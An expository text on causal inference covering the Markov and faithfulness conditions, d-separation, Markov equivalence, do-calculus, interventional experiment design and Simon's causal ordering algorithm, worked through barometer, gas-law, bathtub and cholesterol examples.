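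Which interventions people try depends on what they already believe, but they can learn from the results that they are wrong. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a story about colonial India. A governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting people to hunt them, but people also breed cobras for the money, and some escape. In the formal version, the snake population is at level 1 without a bounty. The governor's model predicts that the bounty will lower it to 0, but it rises to 2. The governor had given this outcome zero probability, so the formula above can't be applied, because the total would be zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore also specify which beliefs a person adopts after evidence that seemed impossible. The governor switches to the correct model and withdraws the bounty.

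Their next example is an imaginary tribe that prays before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe's model and the true model both predict a sunrise after a prayer and differ only about a morning without one. The tribe never skips a prayer because it expects disaster, so its intervention has the predicted result every day and it keeps its false belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the best action, given what people believe, produces only evidence that leaves their beliefs unchanged.

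Beliefs may never settle if chance plays a role. In the third example, a woman repeatedly chooses between left and right. She considers two models. In one, right succeeds 75 percent of the time and left 50 percent, and in the other the rates are reversed. In truth, both succeed half the time. If she keeps choosing right, she wins about half the time, which fits the model in which left is better, so she eventually switches to left. She wins about half the time there too, which fits the model in which right is better, so she eventually switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. She never considers the true model, and she never discards either of her own because any single success or failure is possible under both.

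## Can probabilities show which arrows are causal?

In the noisy barometer example, all eight combinations of pressure, reading and storm occur, so no variable determines another. Three unrelated coin flips also have eight possible combinations. The connections between the variables show only in how often each combination occurs, so we need a weaker relation than "determines" to describe them.

Two variables are associated if learning the value of one can change the probabilities of the other's values, and independent otherwise. A storm comes on 73 percent of days with a low reading (B = 1) and on 17 percent of days with a normal reading, so B and S are associated.

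However, B and S are independent given the pressure P. When the pressure is low, there is a storm on 80 percent of days whether the reading is low (360 of 450 days) or normal (40 of 50 days). When the pressure is normal, there is a storm on 10 percent of days for either reading. Unlike functional dependence, association is not monotonic, because B alone helps predict S but adds nothing once we know P.

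Pearl and Azaria Paz introduced the term "dependency model" for a set of statements of the form "X is independent of Y given Z". A dependence model is instead a set of assignments. For the noisy barometer, the dependency model contains one statement, that B and S are independent given P, and the dependence model contains all eight assignments.

### The Markov condition

The Markov condition connects a causal graph to probabilities by requiring each variable to be independent, given its direct causes, of every variable it does not affect, directly or indirectly. In the fork B ← P → S, P is the only direct cause of S, and S does not affect B. So B and S must be independent given P, as they are in the example.

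The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Pearl and Thomas Verma that the Markov condition holds in every acyclic model with independent error variables. An error variable is an exogenous variable representing all the causes of one variable that the graph omits. In the example, one error variable determines whether the barometer misreads the pressure, and another whether the pressure brings a storm.

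The condition also lets us calculate the probability of each assignment by multiplying together the probability of each variable's value given its direct causes. In the fork, low pressure has probability 0.5. Given low pressure, a low reading has probability 0.9 and a storm has probability 0.8. The product is 0.36, which matches the 360 days out of 1,000.

The encyclopedia lists cases where the Markov condition fails. If X, Y and Z are unrelated, the sums X + Y and Y + Z are still associated because both include Y, although neither sum causes the other. The condition can also fail if a variable is too coarse. If a logbook records the pressure only as low or normal, an accurate barometer still shows how low it is, so the reading and the storm can remain associated given the logbook entry. In quantum physics, measurements on two distant particles can be perfectly correlated although neither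 affects the other and no local common cause explains the correlation.

Randomized trials rely on the Markov condition, which is an argument for accepting it in ordinary cases. If a coin flip decides who gets a drug, nothing else in the model causes the treatment. The condition then implies that the treatment is independent of everything it does not affect, so if the treatment is associated with recovery, it must affect recovery.

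### Chains, forks and colliders

We can find all the independences that follow from a graph by looking at the paths between two variables, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A variable in the middle of a path can be the middle of a chain, the middle of a fork, or a collider, which is a variable that both of its arrows on the path point to.

| Shape | If we know nothing about the middle variable | If we know the middle variable |
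|---|---|---|
| Chain, B → P → S | The ends can be associated | The ends are independent |
| Fork, B ← P → S | The ends can be associated | The ends are independent |
| Collider, x → y ← w | The ends are independent | The ends can be associated |

The staircase light is a collider because both switches affect it. The switches' positions are unrelated overall, but if we look only at cases where the light is off, we can work out one position from the other.

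Learning about an effect of a collider works the same way as learning about the collider itself. On the gas grill, the gas connection and the igniter are independent, and both affect the flame, which cooks the meat. Suppose the meat is still raw after a while on the grill. Learning that someone pressed the igniter then makes it more likely that the gas is disconnected.

A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains

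- a variable in Z that is not a collider on the path, or
- a collider such that neither it nor anything it affects is in Z.

A set of variables Z d-separates two other variables if it blocks every path between them (the d stands for "directional"). In an acyclic graph, the Markov condition is equivalent to the rule that variables d-separated by Z are independent given Z.

### Three graphs for the same probabilities

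P d-separates B from S in the fork B ← P → S and also in the chains B → P → S and S → P → B. All three graphs fit the noisy barometer's probabilities exactly. For example, in the chain S → P → B, a storm has probability 0.45, low pressure given a storm has probability 400/450, and a low reading given low pressure has probability 0.9. The product is again 0.36.

The graphs differ in what they predict about interventions. The table shows the probability of a storm.

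| Graph | No intervention | do(B=1) | do(P=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ← P → S | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| B → P → S | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| S → P → B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the first chain, setting the reading to 1 changes the probability of a storm as much as learning that it is 1, so the result is again 0.73. In the other two graphs, B does not affect S, so setting the reading leaves the probability at 0.45. Setting the pressure to low raises the probability of a storm to 0.8 if P causes S, but has no effect if S causes P.

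These two experiments separate the three graphs. If do(B=1) gives 0.73, the first chain is correct, and if do(P=1) gives 0.45, the second chain is correct. Otherwise, the fork is correct. If we also record the barometer, do(P=1) alone is enough. In the fork and the second chain, do(P=1) raises the probability of a low reading from 0.5 to 0.9. In the first chain, the reading comes before the pressure, so that probability stays at 0.5.

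*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar pair of opposite chains, X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X. Each link copies a two-valued variable but sometimes flips its value. If both links flip it 10 percent of the time, the two chains have the same observed probabilities, but setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second.

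### Faithfulness

The Markov condition alone leaves more than three graphs. A triangle, in which an arrow connects every pair of variables, implies no independences, so it fits any probabilities. We can exclude four of the six triangles for the barometer because they would still satisfy the Markov condition without the arrow between B and S. In the remaining two, B and S both cause P and one of them also causes the other, and removing any arrow would violate the condition.

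We need the faithfulness condition to exclude these two triangles as well. This condition is the converse of the Markov condition and requires every independence in the probabilities to follow from the graph by d-separation. In both triangles, P is a collider, so knowing P creates an association between B and S. They can be independent given P only if the arrow between them happens to cancel that association exactly.

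The main argument for faithfulness is that such coincidences are extremely unlikely. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites a result that, among the probability distributions that fit any given graph, those that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so the chance of a violation would be zero if we picked the distribution at random in any smooth way. Because violations are still possible, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological rule, under which we should prefer a graph that implies an observed independence to one that merely allows it.

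But the distributions found in nature and engineering are not chosen at random. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) argue in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* that cancellation is common in biology because organisms have evolved to keep important quantities stable. Suppose gene A affects gene C directly and also through gene B. If the effect through B offsets the direct effect, C stays constant when A changes. They illustrate this with linear equations like those for birth control pills and thrombosis, but with an independent error of variance 1 for each variable. Let a be the effect of A on B, c the effect of B on C, and b the direct effect of A on C. The covariance of A and C, a measure of their association, is b + ac, which is zero if the two routes cancel.

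With limited data, even an inexact cancellation can hide an association. If a = 0.5, c = 0.8 and b = −0.39, the covariance is 0.01 and the correlation is about 0.008. In a sample of 1,000, the typical chance error of a correlation is about 0.03, so a test would usually miss the association. Near-violations do not have measure zero, and Mazaheri and colleagues cite a 2013 result that they can make up a large share of the possible coefficients. The measure-zero argument is therefore weak for small samples and even weaker for systems that regulate themselves.

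We can detect some violations of faithfulness. If x and w cause y, but x and w happen to be independent whether or not we know y, then no acyclic graph is faithful to the probabilities. This tells us that something is wrong, but not which graph is right.

### Which arrows can observation orient?

Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl proved that two acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, regardless of direction, and the same unshielded colliders. A collider x → y ← w is unshielded if no arrow joins x and w. If we assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes, independences in the data identify the equivalence class but not the graph within it.

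The 25 acyclic graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes:

- The graph without arrows is in a class of its own.
- The six graphs with one arrow form three pairs, since the arrow can point either way.
- The 12 graphs with two arrows form six classes. Three contain a single collider, and the other three each contain a fork and two chains.
- The six triangles form one class, because they have no unshielded colliders.

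Observation therefore identifies the whole graph in only four of the 25 cases: the graph with no arrows and the three unshielded colliders.

An arrow is identifiable from independences if it points the same way in every graph of the class. *Learning Linear Polytree Structural Equation Models* (2021) describes the usual way to display this, a graph that keeps only the arrowheads shared by all the equivalent graphs. For the barometer, this graph has no arrowheads, because reversing either arrow of the fork gives one of the equivalent chains. Reversing both at once would create a collider.

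The arrows into an unshielded collider are always identifiable, and they can determine the direction of other arrows. Suppose two noisy switches x and w affect a light y, and y affects a light meter m. From observation, we can orient x → y and w → y because they form an unshielded collider. We can then orient y → m because an arrow from m to y would create new colliders with x and w. *A Fixed-Parameter Tractable Algorithm for Counting Markov Equivalence Classes* (2023) notes that a set of such inferences, known as Meek's rules, recovers the equivalence class from its adjacencies and colliders.

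Even these conclusions are weaker if there may be hidden common causes. The independences of x → y ← w also fit a model in which one hidden variable causes x and y and another causes y and w. In that model, x does not affect y.

The Markov condition and the absence of superfluous arrows are enough to identify the graph if every combination of values has positive probability, there are no hidden common causes, and we know the time order of the variables. For example, if the pressure comes before the reading and the reading before the storm, the graph must be the fork, because the reading makes no difference to the probability of the storm given the pressure.

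Assumptions about the form of the equations can also help identify the graph. If the equations are linear and the errors are independent, with at most one following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the probabilities identify the whole graph. If all the errors are normal, the probabilities identify only the graph's equivalence class.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a more general limit on what we can learn from data. They distinguish three levels of questions:

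1. Association: how probable is a storm if we see a low reading?
2. Intervention: how probable is a storm if we set the reading to low?
3. Counterfactuals: there was a storm after a low reading, but would there have been one if the reading had been normal?

A structural causal model determines the answers to questions at all three levels. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the answers at one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next.

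For the step from association to intervention, every model, not just almost every model, has another model with the same observed probabilities but different effects of interventions. We can construct one for the barometer by adding a hidden variable with eight values, one for each combination of P, B and S, and giving each value the probability of its combination. P, B and S each take their value from this hidden variable. The observed probabilities are the same as before, but none of the three variables affects another, so setting the pressure to low leaves the probability of a storm at 0.45.

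In some models, experiments do determine every counterfactual. If X := U and Y := X, for example, Y always takes the value to which we set X. "Almost" means that such models have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

Experiments typically can't determine counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died after treatment would have survived without it. Suppose a fair coin decides who gets a treatment, and let U be a second, unobserved fair coin. In one model, patients survive if U = 1, with or without treatment. In the other, treated patients survive if U = 1 and untreated patients survive if U = 0. In both models, half of the patients survive with the treatment and half without it, so no trial can distinguish them. But a treated patient who died must have had U = 0. Without the treatment, this patient would also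 have died in the first model but would have survived in the second.

Ibeling and Icard add that, even if we know the time order of the variables, we cannot statistically verify any assumption strong enough to let us derive counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general.

The theorem does not rule out causal inference from observations. It compares a model with all others on the same observed variables, including those with arbitrary hidden common causes. If we assume there are no hidden common causes, we exclude the rival barometer model with the eight-valued variable. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their result shows the need for causal assumptions, and devote the second half of their paper to what follows from a given graph.

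### Do-calculus

If we know the graph and there are no hidden common causes, we can calculate the effect of any intervention from the observed probabilities. We multiply the factors for the variables as before but leave out the factor for the variable we set. For do(B=1) in the fork, the remaining factors are the probability of the pressure and the probability of a storm given the pressure, so the probability of a storm is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

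Do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995, also works for many graphs with hidden common causes. It has three rules for rewriting a probability that involves interventions, and each applies only if certain variables are d-separated after we delete some arrows. In their simplest form, the rules are:

1. We can ignore an observation of Z if Z and Y are d-separated.
2. We can replace setting Z by observing Z if Z and Y are d-separated once we delete the arrows that leave Z.
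3. We can ignore setting Z if Z and Y are d-separated once we delete the arrows that enter Z.

If the expression also contains an intervention on X, we first delete the arrows into X, and if it contains other observations, we check d-separation given those observations.

The rules explain the results for the three barometer graphs. In the fork, deleting the arrow into B separates B from S, so P(S | do(B)) = P(S) by the third rule. In the chain B → P → S, deleting the arrow out of B separates them, so P(S | do(B)) = P(S | B) by the second rule.

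Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which observation is misleading. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, which nobody can observe. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. Of the patients who get the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of the others. But 25 percent would survive if everyone got the drug, and 40 percent would survive if nobody did. The drug appears to help because doctors give it mostly to resistant patients.

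We can find the true effect without a trial, because resistance affects the choice of treatment only through blood pressure. We calculate the survival rates separately for patients with and without high blood pressure, then average them, weighting each group by its share of the population.

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
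| Normal | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

This applies the back-door criterion, which follows from the second and third rules. We can find the effect of X on Y by adjusting for a set of variables that X does not affect and that blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X.

Sometimes no such set exists, but we can still compute the effect. If a hidden variable causes both X and Y, but X affects Y only through an observed variable Z that the hidden variable does not directly affect, we can estimate the effect of X on Z and the effect of Z on Y separately, then combine them.

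If X affects Y directly and a hidden variable also causes both, observations do not determine the effect of X on Y. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with this graph and the same observed probabilities. Setting X to 1 makes the probability that Y = 1 equal to 5/8 in the first model and 1/4 in the second. Do-calculus is complete, meaning that if its rules cannot derive an effect from the graph and the available probabilities, no other method can without further assumptions.

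### How many experiments fix a graph?

We can use interventions to find an unknown graph. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables, and necessary for some graphs, if each experiment can randomize any number of variables at once. If each experiment randomizes only one variable, N − 1 are enough. For 1,024 variables, these limits are 11 and 1,023 experiments. Both results assume no hidden common causes, selection or cycles.

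Four experiments are enough to find all the arrows among eight variables. One is a passive observation, which shows which pairs are adjacent. For the other three, we give each variable a different binary label from 000 to 111. The first of these experiments randomizes all variables whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in some digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomizes one and not the other. If the pair is adjacent, that experiment shows which way the arrow points.

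With selection and hidden variables, N − 1 single-variable interventions are not always enough, but N are, according to *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026). With cycles, even intervening on every variable separately may not be enough. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) gives lower bounds that depend on the size of the largest group of variables that all affect each other. A loop of three variables requires at least three experiments, each on at least two variables, and hidden common causes raise these bounds.

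*Beyond identifiability* (2026) considers the case where we observe only mixtures of the variables of interest. Under its assumptions, we can still identify the graph from a number of experiments proportional to log N, even if we don't know which variables each experiment changed.

*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies the average case, in which experimenters intervene on randomly chosen single variables. In random graphs with many arrows, the share of arrows they orient wrongly approaches zero as the graph grows. In graphs with few arrows per variable, the average share may stay above zero, but the share in any one graph becomes more predictable as the graph grows. The paper assumes that an intervention detectably changes everything downstream of its target, which excludes cases where effects cancel out.

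Mazaheri and colleagues allow for cancellation by intervening on several variables at once. In the gene example, changing A has no visible effect on C unless we also hold B fixed. They assume only that changing one variable visibly affects another when the only route from the first to the second is a single arrow. The number of interventions they need grows with the square of the number of variables, and some interventions must fix enough variables to block every indirect route between two others. If experimenters can fix only a few variables at a time, some graphs cannot be told apart.

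Even this weaker assumption can fail. Suppose the second switch of the staircase light is hidden and is equally likely to be up or down. The light is then on half the time whichever way an experimenter sets the visible switch, so the experimenter can't tell from the frequencies that the switch affects the light.

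## Can causal direction be read off a set of equations?

A structural equation marks one variable as its output, but most scientific laws do not. For a fixed amount of gas, the ideal gas law relates pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T:

PV = kT

where k is a constant. Any two of these variables determine the third, and nothing in the law makes one of them the effect.

The causal direction among a gas's pressure, volume and temperature depends on its container. *Systems without a Graphical Causal Representation*, by Hausman, Stern and Weinberger, describes gas in a cylinder with a piston, placed in a water bath that controls the gas's temperature. If the piston is locked, the volume can't change, so heating the bath raises the pressure. If the piston can move under a weight, the weight fixes the pressure, so heating the bath raises the volume. The table gives an example in units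 where k = 1.

| | T | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before heating | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| After heating, piston locked | 330 | 110 | 3 |
| After heating, piston free | 330 | 100 | 3.3 |

The causal direction between pressure and volume also depends on whether the piston is locked or free. Locking the piston at a lower position raises the pressure, so volume influences pressure. Adding weight to a free piston compresses the gas, so pressure influences volume.

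### Simon's algorithm

In 1953 the American social scientist Herbert Simon published a procedure for finding such directions, now called the causal ordering algorithm. Druzdzel and Simon (1993), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, explain how it works. It requires a self-contained set of equations, which has as many equations as unknowns and no subset with fewer unknowns than equations. The steps are:

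1. Find the smallest self-contained subsets, meaning those that contain no smaller one.
2. Solve each of them for its unknowns.
3. Substitute the results into the remaining equations, and repeat from step 1 until no equations remain.

When an equation uses a variable's value from an earlier round, we draw an arrow from that variable to each variable the equation helps determine.

For the locked piston, the equations are T = h (the bath sets the temperature), V = v (the lock sets the volume) and PV = kT. The first two have one unknown each, so we can solve them first. Substituting the results into the gas law gives Pv = kh, where P is the only unknown. Since we need T and V to solve for P, the arrows are T → P and V → P.

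For the free piston, we replace V = v with P = w, where w is the pressure that balances the load. T and P are now determined first, and the gas law becomes wV = kh. The arrows are T → V and P → V. The gas law hasn't changed, but it now determines V instead of P because we replaced another equation.

Sometimes the smallest subset contains several equations. Gonçalves and Porto (2015), in *A note on the complexity of the causal ordering problem*, give an example with seven equations, of which only the variables matter:

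| Equation | Variables | Round |
|---|---|---|
| f₁, f₂, f₃ | x₁, x₂ and x₃ respectively | 1 |
| f₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅ | 2 |
| f₅ | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₅ | 2 |
| f₆ | x₄, x₆ | 3 |
| f₇ | x₅, x₇ | 3 |

After the first round, f₄ and f₅ both still contain x₄ and x₅, so we have to solve them together. The algorithm gives no direction between x₄ and x₅.

Searching for self-contained subsets can be slow. Gonçalves and Porto prove that even deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They recommend a faster method by Pandurang Nayak, which pairs each equation with one of its variables, using every variable once, and treats that variable as the equation's output. It then groups variables that form a loop. Several pairings may be possible, but they all give the same groups and the same order between them.

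### What the algorithm takes as given

The algorithm can't determine which variables are exogenous. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, illustrate this with a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading, related only by the equation temperature − reading = 0. If both are endogenous, there is one equation for two unknowns, so no causal direction follows. If only one is exogenous, it causes the other. The reading would realistically cause the temperature only in an unusual case, such as when someone adjusts the heating according to a broken thermometer.

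The algorithm also needs equations that each describe a separate mechanism. Druzdzel and Simon give a model of the share of drunk drivers d, the frequency of accidents a and the death rate in accidents m:

d = e₁

a + c₁d = e₂

m + c₂a = e₃

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ represent outside factors. The algorithm returns d → a → m. Adding the third equation to the first gives d + c₂a + m = e₁ + e₃. Replacing the first equation with this one leaves the solutions the same, but every equation now has at least two unknowns and every pair of equations has three. The algorithm therefore has to solve all three together and no longer returns an order for the variables.

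Druzdzel and Simon reject the new equation because it would describe a single mechanism connecting drinking, accidents and deaths. They acknowledge that no formal test can identify the right equations, since whether an equation describes a mechanism depends on its meaning. Sometimes we can inspect the mechanism, for example by pressing a car's clutch pedal and watching the plates separate. In other cases we rely on theory or on knowledge of laws and institutions.

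The value of one variable can determine which other variables are set from outside. In the full version of the gas example, a setting X is 0 if the piston is free and 1, 2 or 3 if someone has locked it at one of three heights. Hausman and colleagues argue that no single acyclic graph can represent this system, because the arrow between P and V changes direction with X. Drawing both arrows would suggest feedback, but only one direction is active for any given X.

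Simon's algorithm doesn't recover the direction either. We can combine the two cases into one equation, which sets V to the locked volume if X is 1, 2 or 3 and sets P to w if X is 0. Once we know T, P and V are still unknown in both this equation and the gas law, so we have to solve the two equations together. The result correctly shows that the temperature, the load and the setting can affect the pair, but it doesn't show which of P and V affects the other.

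### Two graphs from the same equations

Blom and colleagues turn the algorithm's output into two graphs. They begin with a node for each variable and each equation, which the algorithm groups into clusters of equations and the variables they determine. The *causal ordering graph* has an arrow from a variable to a cluster if the cluster's equations use that variable but don't determine it. The *Markov ordering graph* leaves out the equations and has an arrow from each such variable to each variable in the cluster.

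The causal ordering graph shows the effects of interventions on equations. If we change an equation without changing which variables it contains, only the variables in its cluster and those reachable from that cluster can change. The Markov ordering graph shows conditional independences. If the exogenous variables are random and independent of each other, variables that are d-separated in this graph are independent given the separating set.

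Both results require that each cluster's equations have exactly one solution for the cluster's variables, whatever values come from outside the cluster. For interventions, this must hold before and after the change. Blom and colleagues show why uniqueness matters with the equations y = w and x² = |u|, where w and u are independent. If x is always the positive root, x and y are independent. But the equations also hold if x is the positive root when w is positive and the negative root when w is negative, and then x and y are dependent because they have the same sign.

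Their main example is a bathtub with a running faucet and an open drain, which comes from a 1994 paper by Iwasaki and Simon. When the water level is steady, the equations are as follows, in the form given by Mooij (2026), in *Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*:

- Balance: O = I. The outflow O equals the inflow I.
- Drain: O = K√P. The outflow depends on the drain size K and the water pressure P at the drain.
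- Pressure: P = gD. The pressure depends on gravity g and the depth D.

I, K and g are exogenous. The balance equation determines O, its only unknown. The drain equation then determines P, and the pressure equation determines D. With I = 6, K = 2 and g = 1, the solution is O = 6, P = 9 and D = 9.

| Cluster | Arrows into it from | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Balance equation and O | I | O = I |
| Drain equation and P | O and K | P = (O/K)² |
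| Pressure equation and D | P and g | D = P/g |

The Markov ordering graph is therefore the chain I → O → P → D, plus the arrows K → P and g → D.

Rain falling into the tub, an example from Blom and Mooij's *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021), shows how the two graphs differ. If the rain adds 2 to the inflow, the balance equation becomes O = I + 2, and the solution is O = 8, P = 16 and D = 16. The causal ordering graph allows for all three changes, because the balance equation is in the first cluster and the other two clusters are reachable from it.

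The Markov ordering graph has no node for the balance equation. Since this equation comes from the law for how the depth D changes over time, we might treat the rain as an intervention on D. No arrow leaves D, so we would then wrongly conclude that rain changes only the depth.

Setting the depth directly is ambiguous for the same reason. In a structural causal model, do(D=4) replaces the equation for D, but none of these three equations is assigned to D in advance. Mooij therefore requires us to specify both the equation an intervention replaces and the variable it sets. The table applies three of Mooij's interventions to the numbers above.

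| Way of setting the depth to 4 | Equation replaced | O | P | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the tub at height 4 and keep it completely full | Pressure | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Cut the tub off at height 4 and let it overflow | Balance | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Clog the drain, pipe the inflow past the tub, cut the tub off at height 4 and fill it from a second faucet | Drain | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Only the first leaves the pressure and the outflow unchanged, as the Markov ordering graph would suggest. In the overflowing tub, the order is reversed, so the depth determines the pressure, which determines the flow through the drain.

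### Perfect adaptation

Suppose someone widens the drain from K = 2 to K = 3. At first the pressure is still 9, so the outflow jumps from 6 to 3 × √9 = 9. The water level and pressure then fall until the outflow is 6 again, at a depth of 4. The drain size affects the outflow temporarily, but not its value at equilibrium.

Blom and Mooij call it *perfect adaptation* when a variable responds to a lasting change but eventually returns to its original value. We can detect it by comparing two causal ordering graphs. In the graph for a changing water level, depth, pressure and outflow (O) form one cluster, which K can affect. In the equilibrium graph, no path leads from K to O.

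Another of their examples is a viral infection. The immune response grows at a rate proportional to aN − d, where N is the number of infected cells, a is the rate at which they activate the response and d is the rate at which it fades. An active immune response can therefore be stable only if N = d/a. In their simulation, a = 0.1 and d = 0.25, so N always returns to 2.5, even if the body produces more cells that the virus can infect. The extra cells strengthen the immune response instead.

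Adaptation can cause methods that learn graphs from independences to get causal arrows wrong. In equilibrium data from many bathtubs, K and the outflow O are independent, but they become dependent given the pressure P, so P looks like a collider with an arrow from O to P. Blom and colleagues report that Dash simulated the bathtub to equilibrium and that a standard discovery algorithm then returned the Markov ordering graph. Its arrows run from outflow to pressure to depth, whereas physically the depth creates the pressure that drives the outflow.

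Weinberger (2019) makes the related point that many causal models that seem timeless hold only on a particular timescale. Widening the drain, for example, changes the outflow at first but has no effect on it once the water level has settled.

Blom and Mooij suggest that adaptation could explain some surprising results in biology. They model four proteins that pass on signals in cells. RAS activates RAF, RAF activates MEK and MEK activates ERK, which in turn inhibits RAS. When ERK's activation and deactivation are both close to saturation, the rate at which active ERK changes is approximately

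k × MEK − c

where k measures how strongly MEK activates ERK and c is a constant. At equilibrium this rate is zero, so MEK = c/k. The equation for ERK therefore determines the level of MEK. The equation for MEK then determines RAF, the one for RAF determines RAS, and the one for RAS determines ERK. The Markov ordering graph is MEK → RAF → RAS → ERK, which reverses the first two steps of the signal.

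In their simulation c = 0.84, and a drug that inhibits MEK lowers k from 1.1 to 1.0. This raises the level of active MEK from about 0.76 to 0.84, and the level of RAF also rises. Once we know the level of active MEK, knowing whether a cell received the drug gives no further information about RAF. Given this pattern, a simple discovery algorithm outputs that MEK causes RAF, although in the model RAF activates MEK.

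The evidence from real cells is mixed. In a well-known data set, a MEK inhibitor raised the levels of both active RAF and active MEK. The adaptive model predicts this, but a simple chain from RAF to MEK to ERK does not. However, MEK and ERK appeared independent, which neither model predicts, and Blom and Mooij did not find the independence pattern from their simulation in the data. They claim only that adaptation is one possible explanation for reversed arrows, not that their model is realistic.

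The causal ordering graph can also be misleading, because a path in it shows only that an effect is possible. In Blom and Mooij's model of an enzyme that turns a substrate into a product, two of the equilibrium equations are

k₀ − k₁SE + k₋₁C = 0

k₁SE − (k₋₁ + k₂)C = 0

where S is the substrate, E the free enzyme, C the two bound together, and each k a rate. The graph has a path from the binding rate k₁ to the amount of product. But adding the equations gives k₀ − k₂C = 0, so C doesn't depend on k₁, and neither does the product, which forms from C. If we use this sum in place of the second equation, the path disappears. Combining equations hid the causal order in the drunk-driving model, but here it reveals that an effect is absent.

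### Does the algorithm assume what it returns?

Druzdzel and Simon argue that a typical equation has no causal direction by itself and gains one only in the context of other equations. The equations for a truss in a bridge, for example, may describe only how it connects to the rest of the structure, so what affects what depends on the other parts of the bridge. This is their reply to the objection that causal ordering adds nothing new because whoever wrote the equations must already have put the causal directions into them.

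The gas law supports this reply, since the same equation can determine either the pressure or the volume. But the objection is partly right, because the equation V = v already makes the causal assumption that the volume is set from outside and neither the temperature nor the pressure can affect it. Blom and colleagues say that the division into exogenous and endogenous variables is the only causal knowledge their framework states formally. The choice of equations that describe separate mechanisms is a further assumption.

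These assumptions are weaker than assuming a full causal graph. If we take any acyclic structural causal model, replace every := with =, and record only which variables are exogenous, the algorithm recovers all the directions. When the equations are ordered with causes before effects, the first contains only one endogenous variable, so it must determine that variable. After we substitute its value, the same is true of the next equation, and so on. Blom and colleagues likewise note that the directions in structural equations are redundant if there are no cycles.

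The algorithm also lets us apply Baltag and van Benthem's formula for causal influence to an acyclic model without saying which variable each equation's set of assignments belongs to. We can work that out from the list of exogenous variables. In the barometer example, the set {000, 001, 110, 111} restricts only P and B. Since P is exogenous, the set must belong to B.

We still have to know the separate sets, because if we replace S = P with S = B, the solutions stay the same but the algorithm returns the chain P → B → S.

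## What happens when variables are tied by definition?

Total cholesterol is the sum of the different kinds of cholesterol in the blood. If we count only two kinds, low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL), then

TOT = LDL + HDL

If total cholesterol is defined as the sum of LDL and HDL, then an LDL of 120 mg/dL and an HDL of 70 mg/dL give a total of 190. No drug could lower the total to 180 without changing LDL or HDL, because a total that differs from the sum of its parts is a contradiction. The gas law also relates three quantities, but we can imagine a gas that violates it.

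Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, list other ties of this sort:

- units, such as a weight in pounds and the same weight in kilograms
- mathematics, such as the Cartesian and the polar coordinates of a point
- levels of description, such as the velocities of a gas's molecules and its temperature

A dependence model handles all of these easily by leaving out the impossible assignments. Structural causal models have more trouble. Suppose we write the sum as a structural equation, TOT := LDL + HDL. Changing LDL with HDL held fixed changes TOT, so the graph gets an arrow from LDL to TOT, as if the part caused the whole. The intervention do(TOT=180) then replaces the equation but leaves LDL at 120 and HDL at 70, which sum to 190, so we get the contradiction we wanted to avoid.

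### Variables that can be set independently

One solution is to keep such variables out of the same graph. The philosopher James Woodward, who explains causation through interventions, proposed a requirement called independent fixability. It must be possible for interventions to set all the variables at once to any combination of the values each can have on its own. The interventions only have to be possible without contradiction, even if no one has the technology to carry them out.

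The requirement is that definitions alone rule out no assignment of values to the variables. Pressure, barometer reading and storm meet it. Only the assignments 000 and 111 occur in the original model, but a low reading at normal pressure is not contradictory, since someone could produce one by pushing the needle. A temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit do not meet the requirement, because by definition each Celsius value allows only one Fahrenheit value.

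The requirement also excludes some variables that aren't functionally dependent. LDL and total cholesterol don't determine each other, but they still can't appear together because LDL can't exceed the total. Another example is a point with positive coordinates X and Y, at distance R from the origin and at angle θ above the horizontal axis. Of the six pairs of these variables, X with R and Y with R violate the requirement because neither coordinate can be as large as the distance. The other four pairs meet it. No set of three variables does, because any two of the variables determine the rest.

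The requirement is this strict because methods that infer causes from probabilities go wrong if a graph contains variables that fail it. *Antireductionist Interventionism* (Stern and Eva, 2020) gives the example of a person's current psychology and current brain state, which are correlated. If we apply the Markov condition to these two variables alone, it implies that one causes the other. But they are neither separate in space and time nor open to separate manipulation, as causes and effects should be.

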